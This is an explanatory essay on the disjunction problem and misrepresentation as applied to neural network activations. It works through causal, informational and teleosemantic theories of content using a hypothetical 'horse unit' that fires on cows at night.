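# Misrepresentation and the disjunction problem for neural network activations

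## What does it mean to say that an activation is wrong?

In the philosophy of mind, misrepresentation occurs when a state has a definite content and that content does not hold. *Introduction to the topical collection 'locating representations in the brain'* (Robins and De Brigard, 2024) uses the example of someone who sees a twig and takes it for a snake. That person is in a state about a snake, but no snake is there. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current image recognition and language systems, often report that some number inside a network stands for a horse, a noun or a bridge. If such a report is true, the number should sometimes be wrong. Explaining what would make it wrong is difficult because of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state stands for whatever causes it, then a state caused by horses and by some cows stands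 for "horse or one of those cows", and it is never mistaken.

Suppose a hidden unit in an image network fires strongly on pictures of horses and hardly at all on most other pictures, so researchers call it the horse unit. It then fires just as strongly on a photograph of a cow in a dark field. This example is invented, but philosophers use similar ones. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a horse in poor light that triggers the state that dogs normally trigger.

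### Layers, activations and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a chain of layers. For an image network, the input is a grid of pixel values. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those values by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation for that image, and a layer's activations, listed in order, form its activation vector. Each later layer performs the same kind of calculation on the vector from the layer before it, and the last layer's numbers serve as scores for the possible labels. A unit "fires" when its activation is high. Landau and Keren note that early layers in image classifiers may come to respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects.

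The weights usually start out random, and training changes them. The designers choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. In ordinary training of this sort, the loss includes no target for a unit in the middle of the network. A researcher named the horse unit after training, based on the pictures that activated it.

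Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a very small network for a matching game. The input encodes two shapes and two faces, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The variables x₃ and x₄ represent the faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for no smile. One unit in the first layer computes max(0, x₃ − x₄) and its neighbour computes max(0, x₄ − x₃). When both faces smile, both units give 0. When only the first face smiles, they give 1 and 0. The two activations are therefore equal exactly when the expressions match, and neither unit carries that information alone.

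This is why researchers do not always look for one unit per property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early work on image classifiers suggested that single units encode attributes such as "red" or "vertical edge". Many researchers now suppose that networks spread a property across many units, as a direction in the space of activation vectors. To measure how far a vector points in a direction, researchers multiply each activation by a fixed coefficient and add the products. The least confusing way to use the word "feature" is for a unit or direction that researchers have labelled with a property. The example changes very little if the horse unit turns out to be a horse direction. The night cow still produces an off-target firing, which means that the feature fires on an input that lacks the property in its label, whether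 or not anything has gone wrong.

### Probes and interventions

One common test for a feature is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the trained network on many inputs, records the activations at one layer, and labels each input for the property of interest, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The researcher then trains the probe to predict those labels from the activations alone, without changing the original network.

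A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property. It does not show that the network uses that information, and Belinkov counted this among the method's main limitations. In one study he reviewed, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property off the activations. A probe can also make mistakes of its own. If it outputs "horse" for the night cow, its training may be at fault, and the activations may differ from those for a horse in some way that the probe missed.

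To find out whether the rest of the network uses an activation, researchers perform an activation intervention. They overwrite one or more activations during a run and let the remaining layers, called the downstream system, compute an output from the altered values. The variants are ablation, which removes a feature's contribution; patching, which inserts the value the feature had on some other input; and steering, which pushes the activation vector along a chosen direction.

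Suppose that in the matching game the shapes match and both faces smile, so the correct answer is "yes". A researcher then overwrites the first of the two face units with 1. The downstream system receives the same values it would receive if only the first face smiled, and the output becomes "no". Without altering either face, the researcher has learned how the network would respond to a mismatch.

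### Two senses of "representation"

In machine learning, "representation" often just means an intermediate activation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls this the thinner use of the word, since every internal state qualifies. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review that covers philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, describe a similar notion, on which any non-constant function of some data represents that data. They consider it valuable because it lets engineers study how a layer organises or compresses information without first arguing over whether its states are representations in some stricter sense. But the thin notion gives no way to pick out misrepresentations, because the horse unit's activation on the photograph of the cow at night is a function of that photograph, like every other activation in the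 network.

Philosophers of cognitive science use "representation" more narrowly, for an internal state that is about something and whose being about it helps explain what the system does. Saying that a system represents a property in this sense supports the further claim that it would have failed at its task had it not represented the property. Harding argues that many explanations of language models rely on this stronger sense even when the researchers officially use the weaker one. That seems right, since someone who explains an output by saying that the network "detected a horse" is claiming more than that some number was high.

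The stronger sense requires a distinction between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that represents something, and the content is what it represents. If the horse unit has an activation of 8.2, that number is the vehicle, or part of it; the next layer multiplies it by a weight and adds it to other products. The content, if the label is correct, is that there is a horse in the picture. According to Williams and colleagues, researchers often use "feature" for both, so that it refers to a direction in activation space in one sentence and to the Golden Gate Bridge in another. The ambiguity matters because a vehicle alone is neither right nor wrong, so an activation of 8.2 is an error only if it has a content that the picture doesn't match.

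A single activation value also has no content in isolation. Harding takes the natural vehicle for representation in a neural network to be the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs, because a single message is informative only relative to some way of decoding it. For example, nobody could interpret an activation of 8.2 without knowing that the unit stays near zero for chairs and rises for horses. So when we call the activation for the cow at night wrong, we are comparing it with the pattern of the unit's activations on other inputs.

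### Wrong outputs and wrong inner states

Harding gives an example that separates two kinds of error. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose researchers train it further on CoLA, a collection of more than 10,000 sentences from the linguistics literature with experts' judgments of their acceptability (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018, *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*). A classifier on top of BERT takes an activation vector from the final layer and outputs probabilities for "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". Suppose it assigns the higher probability to "ungrammatical" for the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher proposes that something inside BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb, although it is a noun in this sentence.

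Harding offers this as a toy case and does not report that BERT fails on the sentence. The output error is easy to establish, because the corpus lists the sentence as acceptable (confirmed in the copy on Hugging Face) and the output classifies it as unacceptable. The inner error, that the network represents "waltzes" as a verb, is a hypothesis about the cause. It is reasonable because "waltzes" can be a verb, and a sentence with "danced" and "waltzes" as two bare verbs in a row would be ungrammatical. The later layers would then have produced the appropriate result from a wrong intermediate state. But the same output could arise if the inner state represents "waltzes" as a noun and the later layers mishandle the phrase "across the room", or if the network has no information about parts of speech at all. In that last case there would be no inner error, since Harding holds that a network that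 does not represent a property does not misrepresent it either.

Inner errors can also occur without any output error. The matching game has one intermediate result for the shapes and another for the faces, and the answer depends only on whether the two agree. If both are wrong, they agree or disagree just as they would if both were right, so the answer is still correct. Counting wrong outputs is therefore a poor way to estimate the number of wrong inner states.

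A network can make any of these errors without malfunctioning. When the horse unit fires in response to a cow seen at night, every multiplication and addition may be correct given the weights. When we call the activation wrong, we are making a claim about its relation to the cow.

### Two readings of the night cow

On the error reading, the horse unit's content is "horse", and it misrepresents the cow in this photograph as a horse. On the tracking reading, the unit correctly registers some other or wider property that the cow has. That property might be a bare disjunction, "horse or cow at night", or something that horses and dimly lit cows share, such as a large four-legged outline with no visible horns. The outline hypothesis is more informative because it predicts that a deer at dusk will also activate the unit, whereas the disjunction only lists the cases that researchers have already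 found.

Baker and colleagues discuss a parallel in human vision. People often see faces in electrical sockets. Suppose that a brain area which responds to faces responds in the same way to face-like objects. We can then say that its activity accurately represents "face or face-like object". But if we assume that the area's task is to identify other people, its response to a socket is a mistake. The brain recordings are the same under both descriptions, so whether the response is an error depends on what we assume the task to be.

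In the matching game, Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the intended procedure almost perfectly, except that one pair of unlike inputs puts it into the state that normally goes with like pairs, and it outputs the wrong label. One natural description is that the network has misrepresented the pair as the same. Another is that it has carried out, without error, a slightly different procedure, identical to the first except that its inner variable takes the value "same" for this pair as well. Judged case by case, the second description is more accurate.

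Geiger and colleagues mention two considerations in favor of the intended procedure. It is simpler, and a habit of attributing simpler procedures may lead to better predictions. The network may also belong to a larger system that treats the wrong label as an error and tends to correct it, in which case the intended procedure describes the behavior that the system is correcting the network towards. They conclude that inner misrepresentation seems to depend on our being entitled to prefer some descriptions over others that fit the network more closely. The same issue is central to the night cow. The error reading keeps the label simple by allowing an exception, and its defenders need to explain why the exception should count against the unit and not against the label.

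Whether researchers take the unit to represent "horse" or "horse or cow at night" affects how they label and score it. If 95 of its 100 strongest firings are on horses and five are on cows at night, the unit is right 95 times under the first label and 100 times under the second. Anyone who uses the unit to detect horses needs the first figure.

The choice of reading also affects how we explain and repair an error. Suppose the network's final output for the photograph is "horse". The output is wrong on both readings, but the source of the error differs. If the unit misrepresents the cow as a horse, the error began in earlier layers, and the later layers did what they should do for a horse. If the unit accurately registers a four-legged outline, the error arises in later layers, which give that outline too much weight as evidence of a horse. Baker and colleagues call this second pattern misuse.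 Their example is a person in prism glasses who reaches to one side of an object, even though the visual system still carries good information about the object's location.

An engineer who accepts the error reading would therefore try to change the earlier layers until the unit no longer activates for cows in the dark. An engineer who accepts the tracking reading would leave the unit unchanged and adjust how later layers combine it with other evidence, such as signs of horns or an udder. Retraining the whole network on more night photographs could change both the earlier and later layers, so the difference matters most to researchers who want to repair a single component.

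## Why does content fixed by causes or correlation leave no room for error?

Choosing between the error reading and the tracking reading requires a theory of what gives an activation its content. Causation is the obvious place to look: horses make the horse unit fire, so the unit represents horses. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this idea its barest form, the crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it. He stated the theory in order to show why it fails. Applied to the horse unit, his argument runs as follows:

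1. A state represents whatever reliably causes it.
2. Horses reliably cause the unit to fire, and so do cows at night.
3. The unit therefore represents the disjunctive property of being a horse or a cow at night.
4. A cow at night has that property.
5. So when a cow at night makes the unit fire, the unit's content holds, and there is no error.

The argument applies to any concept, not only cows. If a moose in fog also reliably activates the unit, the theory adds foggy moose to the unit's content, and every apparent mistake becomes one more thing the unit represents. Fodor rejected the premise that a representation's content is whatever reliably causes it, because a representation must be able to be wrong.

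The word "reliably" leaves very little room for error in a network. It excludes from the content a cause that triggered the state only once, by a fluke. But once training has ended, an image network normally computes the same activation every time it receives the same pixels, so a photograph that wrongly activates the unit once will do so every time.

Another response is to question step 3. In *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations*, Cash describes a woman, Diedre, who learns to recognise kangaroos and later reacts in the same way to a wallaby. Cash argues that if her training contrasted kangaroos only with walruses, her inner state may have the content "a beast that gets about by hopping on its back legs", which is true of wallabies and isn't a list of alternatives. Cash adds that the label "kangaroo" misleads us from the start, whereas "representation #7934"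 would have raised no expectations. The same warning applies when a researcher names a unit after looking at the images that activate it most. But a better description still leaves no room for error, because if a cardboard kangaroo also sets off Diedre's state, the crude causal theory implies that the content includes it too.

### Dretske's definition and a thousand photographs

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) used probabilities in place of bare causes. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, by Artiga and Sebastián, reports his definition: a state R carries information about S if, given certain background conditions, P(S | R), the probability that S holds when R occurs, is 1, while P(S) is below 1 given those conditions alone. Smoke carries information about fire in this sense if, in the circumstances, there is never smoke without fire.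 If a state's content is the information it carries, that content cannot be false, because a state that sometimes occurs without S never carried the information that S.

In a made-up test set of 1,000 photographs, 400 show horses, 50 show cows at night, 150 show cows in daylight and 400 show other things. The horse unit fires on all 400 photographs of horses and all 50 of cows at night, and on nothing else.

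| Candidate content | Images that have it | P(content, given firing) | P(firing, given content) | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 400 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Cow at night | 50 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Horse or cow at night | 450 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Any cow | 200 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Horse or any cow | 600 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The last column gives the mutual information between the firing and the content, which is how much, on average, learning about one reduces our uncertainty about the other. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The unit fires on 45% of the photographs, so our uncertainty about whether it will fire starts at −0.45 log₂ 0.45 − 0.55 log₂ 0.55, or 0.99 bits. If we learn that the photograph shows a horse, no uncertainty is left. If we learn that it doesn't, 0.41 bits are left, because the unit fires on 50 of the other 600 photographs. The remaining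 uncertainty averages 0.6 × 0.41, or 0.25 bits, so the mutual information is 0.99 − 0.25, or 0.74 bits.

By Dretske's definition, the firing does not carry the information that there is a horse, since 0.89 is less than 1. It does carry the information that there is a horse or a cow at night, but also that there is a horse or a cow of any kind, so the definition alone doesn't single out one content. We could choose the candidate about which the firing carries the most information, but that is "horse or cow at night", at 0.99 bits. On the error reading, this is the wrong answer, and measuring the correlation more carefully only strengthens the case for it.

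A theory can allow for error by requiring less than certainty. Sober, Shapiro and Roche point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that misrepresentation is possible if a belief's content is whatever the belief is positively correlated with. The firing raises the probability of a horse from 0.4 to 0.89, so on this view the unit can represent horses and sometimes be wrong. But it also raises the probability of a cow at night from 0.05 to 0.11, and that of the disjunction, horse or cow at night, from 0.45 to 1. Sober and his co-authors appeal to natural selection to explain why an organism would have a belief with one content rather than a disjunctive one.

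Explaining error and excluding unwanted causes are separate tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives an example in which the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of dogs. That person believes nothing false, but a causal theory still has to explain why the thought is about dogs and not about the disjunction "dogs or questions about Fido".

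### The distance problem

A chain of causes connects a horse to the horse unit. Light reflects off the animal, a camera sensor records it, a file stores the pixel values, and the early layers respond to edges and outlines. The unit covaries with every link in this chain, so a theory of content has to explain why the unit represents the animal and not, for example, its silhouette. Philosophers call this the distance or distality problem.

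In a network, a unit's firing can't carry more information about a distant cause, such as a horse, than about the pixels, because the horse can affect the unit only through the pixels. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let A be the set of all pixel arrays on which the unit fires. With the weights fixed, the unit fires if and only if the input belongs to A, so the firing carries the full 0.99 bits about A in the test set, and the maximum possible in any other set. Suppose that a large four-legged outline appears in exactly the 450 photographs that make the unit fire. The firing then carries 0.99 bits about the outline, about the disjunction and about membership of A. A photograph of a deer at dusk could separate the outline from the disjunction, but if the unit's content is that the pixels belong to A, no photograph could make it wrong, since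 it fires on all the members of A and nothing else.

Artiga and Sebastián make the same objection about the brain. Researchers usually think the fusiform face area represents faces. Its activity will normally depend more closely on activity at earlier stages of vision than on faces, so a theory on which brain activity represents whatever it depends on most strongly implies that the area represents another part of the brain.

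Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, accept a version of this conclusion for feed-forward networks, in which activations pass from input to output without loops. They imagine a network that is supposed to judge people's ages but has learned to respond to visible signs such as wrinkles. It classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old". On their view, the network makes no mistake by its own standards, because it has correctly indicated visible wrinkles. They think that a state misrepresents only if the system itself could discover the mistake, as a person who mistakes a rope for a snake can by looking again. An image classifier that processes each photograph once will not meet this condition. Their verdict also assumes that the network represents wrinkles rather than age, which the distance problem leaves open.

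### A learning period

Dretske knew that his definition left no room for error, so he applied it only to a learning period. Whatever causes a state during that period fixes its content, and anything else that causes it afterwards produces a misrepresentation. In Cash's account of the proposal, the teacher must supply a sample wide enough that only the right things cause the state.

Researchers know far more about a network's learning period than about an animal's. The network's learning period ends when they stop changing the weights, and if they have kept the training set, they have a record of every image the network learned from. Suppose this training set contained horses and daytime cows but no cows at night, and that by the end of training the unit fired only on the horses. By Dretske's rule the unit represents horses, so if it fires on a cow at night in the test set, it misrepresents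 the cow as a horse.

Fodor objected that causal laws also cover what would have happened. If a cow at night can activate the unit after training, it would also have done so during training if the network had been shown one. So training connected the unit to horses or cows at night, and the sample lacked such cows only by accident. Cash cites Kim Sterelny's reply that a correlation can be reliable even if it could have failed, since otherwise no physical device would be reliable. Cash also considers limiting a state's content to things that have actually caused the state, rather than things that would cause it.

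Networks allow a further reply to Fodor's objection, because "if anyone had shown it one" can mean two things. A researcher could show the photograph to a copy of the network saved late in training, without changing any weights, and the unit would probably fire. But if the photograph had been in the training set with the label "cow", the training algorithm would have adjusted the weights to make the output "cow" more likely, and the unit might have stopped firing on such pictures. Fodor considers only exposure to the image, whereas learning from labels involves correction. This weakens his objection, but the correction acts on the output, so the later layers might have learned to discount the unit while it went on firing as before.

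In a training set without cows at night, "horse" and "horse or cow at night" apply to the same images. A list of those images doesn't favour either one, so the rule yields "horse" only if we have already excluded the disjunction on other grounds, such as simplicity. Now suppose that the training set did contain cows at night, correctly labelled, and that the unit fired on them anyway. The rule then makes them part of the content, so the firing counts as correct. Firing on cows at night can therefore be an error only if the training set left them out, which is the opposite of what an engineer would want. Artiga and Sebastián note a widely held view that Dretske's original difficulties return within the learning period, and this is one example.

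Information theory assumes that its sources are ergodic, which roughly means that a long enough sample reveals the source's probabilities. Isaac (2018) argues that potential violations of this assumption offer a new way to explain misrepresentation in naturalistic terms. A network that learned from daylight photographs and then has to work at night may be an example. But the change of light doesn't settle whether the unit's earlier content was "horse" or the disjunction.

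### Normal or ideal conditions

Cash treats the learning period as one instance of a general strategy, which is to pick out some special circumstances and let only the causes that operate in them fix the content. Good viewing conditions could also serve as the special circumstances. In bright light the unit fires for horses but not for cows, so on this version it represents horses. When it fires for a cow at night, it makes an error, because darkness is a poor condition for looking at animals. A researcher could apply this rule using well-lit photographs, without knowing how the unit was trained.

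The usual objection is that nobody can say which conditions are ideal without first deciding what the state represents. Daylight is ideal for recognising horses but useless for recognising stars. Suppose that a brown cow, photographed from behind at noon, also sets off the unit. A defender of the rule would have to add "seen from the side" to the ideal conditions, and keep adding clauses to exclude other mistakes until only horses set off the unit. The defender would then be using the content "horse" to choose the conditions that were supposed to determine it. Landau and Keren mention a related worry, that a causal theory has to explain why a state represents a dog and not a dog-under-ideal-conditions.

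The best reply is to define normal conditions without mentioning horses. For a network, researchers could call a photograph normal if its brightness, contrast and sharpness fall within the range that covers most of the training images. That definition isn't circular, but it may not make the content "horse". If many training photographs were dark, darkness counts as normal, and the content again includes cows at night. For a network meant to spot cattle on unlit roads, darkness would be the condition that matters most. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that ties content to function, instead defines normal conditions as those in which a state acquired its function, so it relies on something other than correlation.

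### The strongest correlation

Some later theories drop both certainty and special circumstances, and let a state represent whatever it is most strongly correlated with. Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, whether or not a member of that class caused it on a given occasion. Artiga and Sebastián state the theory as two conditions. An internal state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if and only if:

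1. P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) for every other candidate Sⱼ, so that nothing else sets off the state as dependably;
2. P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ) for every other internal state Rⱼ, so that no other state is as good a sign of Sᵢ.

The second condition stops a state that responds to all mammals from representing dogs when another state is a better sign of dogs.

On the test set, the unit fires on every horse and on every cow at night, so both probabilities are 1. Neither exceeds the other, so under the first condition the unit represents neither. If it fired on only 30 of the 50 cows at night, the probability of firing would be 1 for horses, 0.6 for cows at night and 0.96 for the disjunction. The unit would then represent horses, and the 30 firings would be errors. However, mutual information, which is averaged over the whole set, would still be higher for the disjunction (0.87 bits) than for "horse"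 (0.81 bits). Whether those firings are errors therefore depends on which measure of correlation the theory uses.

*Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (Usher, 2004) treats misrepresentation as a normal by-product of sorting things into categories with a noisy brain. A trained network that gives the same output for the same input has no such noise, and its mistakes on cows at night are systematic. Usher also discusses a case in which current correlations and learning history support different contents. When the monkeys' task changed, cells in their prefrontal cortex that had responded to pictures of cats began to respond to long-legged animals. Usher holds that the cells then represented long-legged animals, whatever they had responded to before. The same rule would give the horse unit a new content if researchers retrained the network and the unit began to respond to something else.

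Artiga and Sebastián's main objection is based on systematic mistakes. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. If a predator's inner state responds equally to the two, the first condition cannot make it a representation of bees. Yet the predator's caution makes sense only if the state means something like "bee" or "dangerous animal". Robert Rupert, who defends a related theory, allows a state to have a disjunctive content when two kinds of thing trigger it about equally often. The predator's state would then mean "bee or dronefly" and would be correct for both. Artiga and Sebastián reply that some states do have disjunctive contents, such as visual states that respond identically to two physically different colours, and that statistics alone can't distinguish those states from systematic errors.

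They also object that the theory makes content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what a frog's state represents. The objection applies to some measures more than others. The probability that the unit fires on a horse stays at 1 however many cows at night we add to the test set, so the first condition is unaffected. But average mutual information would change. Once cows at night outnumbered horses, the unit's firing would carry more bits about those cows than about horses, even though the network's weights were the same.

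Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, has a reply that fits the night cow case well. He measures a state's correlations "under all stimulus conditions" and rules out candidates that have a condition built into them, such as "cow at night", which combines an animal with a level of light. The remaining rivals to "horse" are "cow" and "horse or cow", in any light. The unit fires on every horse, a quarter of all cows, and three quarters of all horses and cows taken together. Average information is also higher for "horse", at 0.74 bits, than for "horse or cow", at 0.51 bits. Rupert reaches the same verdict by restricting the candidates to natural kinds, since cows at night are not an obvious natural kind.

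This proposal handles the example better than any other correlational proposal, but it does so by restricting the candidates, and that restriction doesn't come from the correlations. In a photograph, both the darkness and the cow are patterns of pixel values. Eliasmith relies on other sciences to distinguish objects from the conditions in which we see them, which is reasonable for a biologist but doesn't make the distinction a fact about the network. The restriction also allows "large four-legged outline", which mentions no viewing condition. Eliasmith also accepts that some disjunctions are correct. If a person can't tell dogs from cats in any circumstances, he says, that person's state represents both, and calling a cat a dog is a mistake only by other people's standards. By the same reasoning, a network that never separated horses from cows would be wrong only by the standards of the people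 who labelled its images.

Eliasmith's replies to the distance problem carry over less well. He argues that a dog is a simpler referent than the huge set of photons that have bounced off it, that dogs can also be heard, smelled and touched, and that we go on to treat the thing we represent as vicious or friendly, which makes no sense for photons. An image classifier receives only pixels, so the second argument doesn't apply to it, though it would have some force for a network that also took in sound or text. The third argument depends on how the system uses the state, not just on what the state correlates with. Elsewhere Eliasmith excludes any referent that is itself part of the system's computation, which would prevent the horse unit from representing an earlier layer. Artiga and Sebastián answer that this rule still allows referents outside the system, such as photons and face-like objects,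 and that it wrongly rules out cases where one brain state represents another.

Theories that define content purely by causes and probabilities may face a general obstacle. Roche and Sober (2019), in *Disjunction and distality*, examined eight basic theories of this kind and 240 hybrids of them. Some solved the disjunction problem and some solved the distance problem, but none solved both. Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, has since proposed another theory based on information and claims it solves the problems of misrepresentation and disjunction. Roche and Sober's result suggests that the harder test for any such theory is to solve the distance problem as well.

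### Correlation across many networks

Landau and Keren apply the disjunction problem to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, different models develop increasingly similar representations as they grow, because they are all approximating the same reality. The evidence comes from a measure called kernel alignment. To compare two models, researchers calculate how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then check whether the same pairs are similar in both. Huh and colleagues found that alignment rises as models get larger and better, even between different types of models, such as those trained on images and those trained on text.

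Landau and Keren object that alignment of this kind can't determine what the activations represent. If two networks both place cows at night close to horses, they agree perfectly on those pairs whether both are misrepresenting the cows or both are correctly registering an outline. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence supports only a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Their objection doesn't affect the more modest reading of the hypothesis, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of their data.

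Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that larger models have more chance correlations between activations and target properties. When they corrected for this, many of the reported alignment effects disappeared, though some local similarities remained. Landau and Keren take this as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, but chance correlations are better seen as a separate difficulty. They cast doubt on how well two networks agree, and the disjunction problem would remain even if the networks agreed completely.

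Baker and colleagues sort concepts of representation into three levels. At Level 1, the thin notion, carrying information is enough for representation, and they too find that this provides no principle for identifying misrepresentation. In their example, the visual states of a person wearing prism glasses carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. Similarly, if a reversed version of the horse unit fired on exactly the 550 photographs that leave the original silent, it would still carry 0.74 bits about horses, although it would now fire when there was no horse. Level 1 also allows one state to have many contents at once. At this level, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a piece of texture.

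Level 2 also requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that later processing could use. Level 3 requires the system to actually use it. Goals provide a standard that correlations lack. If the network's task is to find horses, firing in response to a cow can count as a failure even though it carries 0.99 bits about "horse or cow at night".

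## Does training give an activation a function it can fail to perform?

A heart that has stopped beating is failing because it still has the function of pumping blood, which a stone never had. Teleosemantics applies the same standard to representation. If a state has the function of indicating horses, it misrepresents when it occurs and there is no horse.

This helps only if functions are matters of fact. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue between John and Steve, gives the usual account of functions, which Steve credits to the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Pumping is the function because it helped ancestral animals survive, which is part of why hearts exist today. The noise plays no part in that explanation, so it is a by-product. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call this the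 selected-effects theory and describe it as the dominant view of functions. They add that learning during an individual's life can also confer functions.

John suggests that interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, should look at what training optimised an activation vector for, and not only at what the vector does. On his view, if training optimised a vector to fire exactly when horses are present, the vector represents horses, even if the optimisation was imperfect and the vector sometimes fires when there is no horse. He isn't sure that functions are the right solution, but he thinks that, unlike purely correlational methods, they at least address misrepresentation.

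### What training rewards

For a single weight, we can follow this advice with arithmetic. Suppose the network learned from 1,000 photographs with the same make-up as the earlier test set. The horse unit's activation is 8.2 on the 400 horses and the 50 cows at night, and 0 on the other 550 photographs. Suppose also that the unit feeds directly into the final scores, so that the network multiplies its activation by a weight w and adds the product to the score for "horse". The network converts its scores into probabilities, and the loss for a photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Under gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, each photograph changes w by

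η (y − p) a

where η is a small step size, a is the activation, p is the probability that the network gave to "horse", and y is 1 if the label is "horse" and 0 if it isn't.

If p is 0.7 whenever the unit fires, each horse raises w by 0.3 × 8.2, or 2.46 steps, and each cow at night lowers it by 0.7 × 8.2, or 5.74. The other photographs have no effect because a is 0. Over the whole set, the 400 horses add 984 steps and the 50 cows at night subtract 287, so w rises by 697. The weight grows because the unit fires on horses, despite its also firing on cows at night. If nothing else in the network separates the two, growth stops when 400(1 − p) equals 50p, at a p of about 0.89.

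The unit fires for horses and also for cows at night, so correlations in the finished network don't distinguish the two. During training, however, firing lowered the loss on horses and raised it on cows at night, and a theory of function can use that difference.

### Four theories of the unit's function

In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske proposed that a state's content is what it has the function of indicating, whether or not it does so on a given occasion. If the horse unit has the function of indicating horses, it is in error when it responds to the cow at night. But Dretske doubted that simple detectors have functions of this kind. His example was a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull it down along the Earth's magnetic field, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. A bar magnet held nearby can draw it up into that water,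 where it dies. We could say that the bacterium's magnets misrepresented the direction of oxygen-free water, or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field, which was a bad guide to oxygen. Dretske thought that the bacterium's need for oxygen-free water didn't settle which description is right.

Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing if it can detect that thing by several routes and learn new ones, since no fixed list of cues then matches what the state indicates. The horse unit might respond to manes, hooves and outlines, and the list probably changed during training. Once the weights stop changing, though, the list is fixed, so the trained unit is more like the bacterium.

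Millikan bases a state's content on what the state's users need. In "Biosemantics" (1989) she discusses beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn of danger. Other beavers dive when they hear a slap, and diving has helped them only when there was danger. The slap therefore means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. In the network, the downstream system uses the unit's activation to raise the score for "horse", and raising that score lowered the loss only on photographs labelled "horse". On Millikan's theory the unit's content is "horse", and its firing on the cow at night is an error. This holds even if the training set was full of cows at night and the unit fired on all of them. Millikan's theory thus avoids one of the oddest results of Dretske's older learning-period rule, which counted those firings as correct.

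Karen Neander starts with the mechanisms that produce the state. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) summarise her toad example in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. A toad's visual states fire in response to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection favoured these states because they helped toads to catch flies, but Neander takes their content to be "small, dark, moving", because the toad's visual system has the function of responding to those features. A toad that snaps at a rolling pellet has therefore represented it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. The horse unit's activation is produced by the earlier layers of the network, which respond to shapes and shading. If they respond to a large four-legged outline with no visible horns, then that outline is the content, and the unit represents the cow correctly. The later layers make the mistake by treating the outline as a horse. The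 unit could still misrepresent, for example if random speckles in an image made it fire when there was no outline.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea starts with outcomes that evolution or learning has stabilised, then asks which correlations between inner states and the world explain how the system achieves them. Here the outcome is that the network outputs "horse" for pictures of horses. The unit's correlation with horses explains this directly, whereas its correlation with outlines explains it only if we add that such outlines usually belong to horses. Shea's theory therefore supports the error reading. Harding later adapted the theory for experiments on language models.

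### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

Natural selection works on populations whose members vary at random, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent adjusts one set of weights, and not at random.

Goldstein and Levinstein dismiss the objection that training lacks the randomness of natural selection. They argue that in both cases an optimisation process creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) likewise counts gradient descent as cumulative selection on a network's parameters, although the gradient biases the variation.

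A bigger difference is the absence of rivals in training. Variants of an organism live and die, but the algorithm only calculates how a slightly different weight would have changed the loss, and no network with that weight has to exist beforehand. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as a selective force that amplifies helpful patterns of weights and weakens others, which would make those patterns the rivals. That is a fair description of many training runs, but a theory of function may not need rivals. A selected-effects theory requires that a thing be there because of what it did in the past. The weight w has its present value because the unit's earlier firings coincided with the label "horse", whether or not any competitor was eliminated or weakened. Shea's theory, which accepts learning from feedback as a source of functions, doesn't require a competitor.

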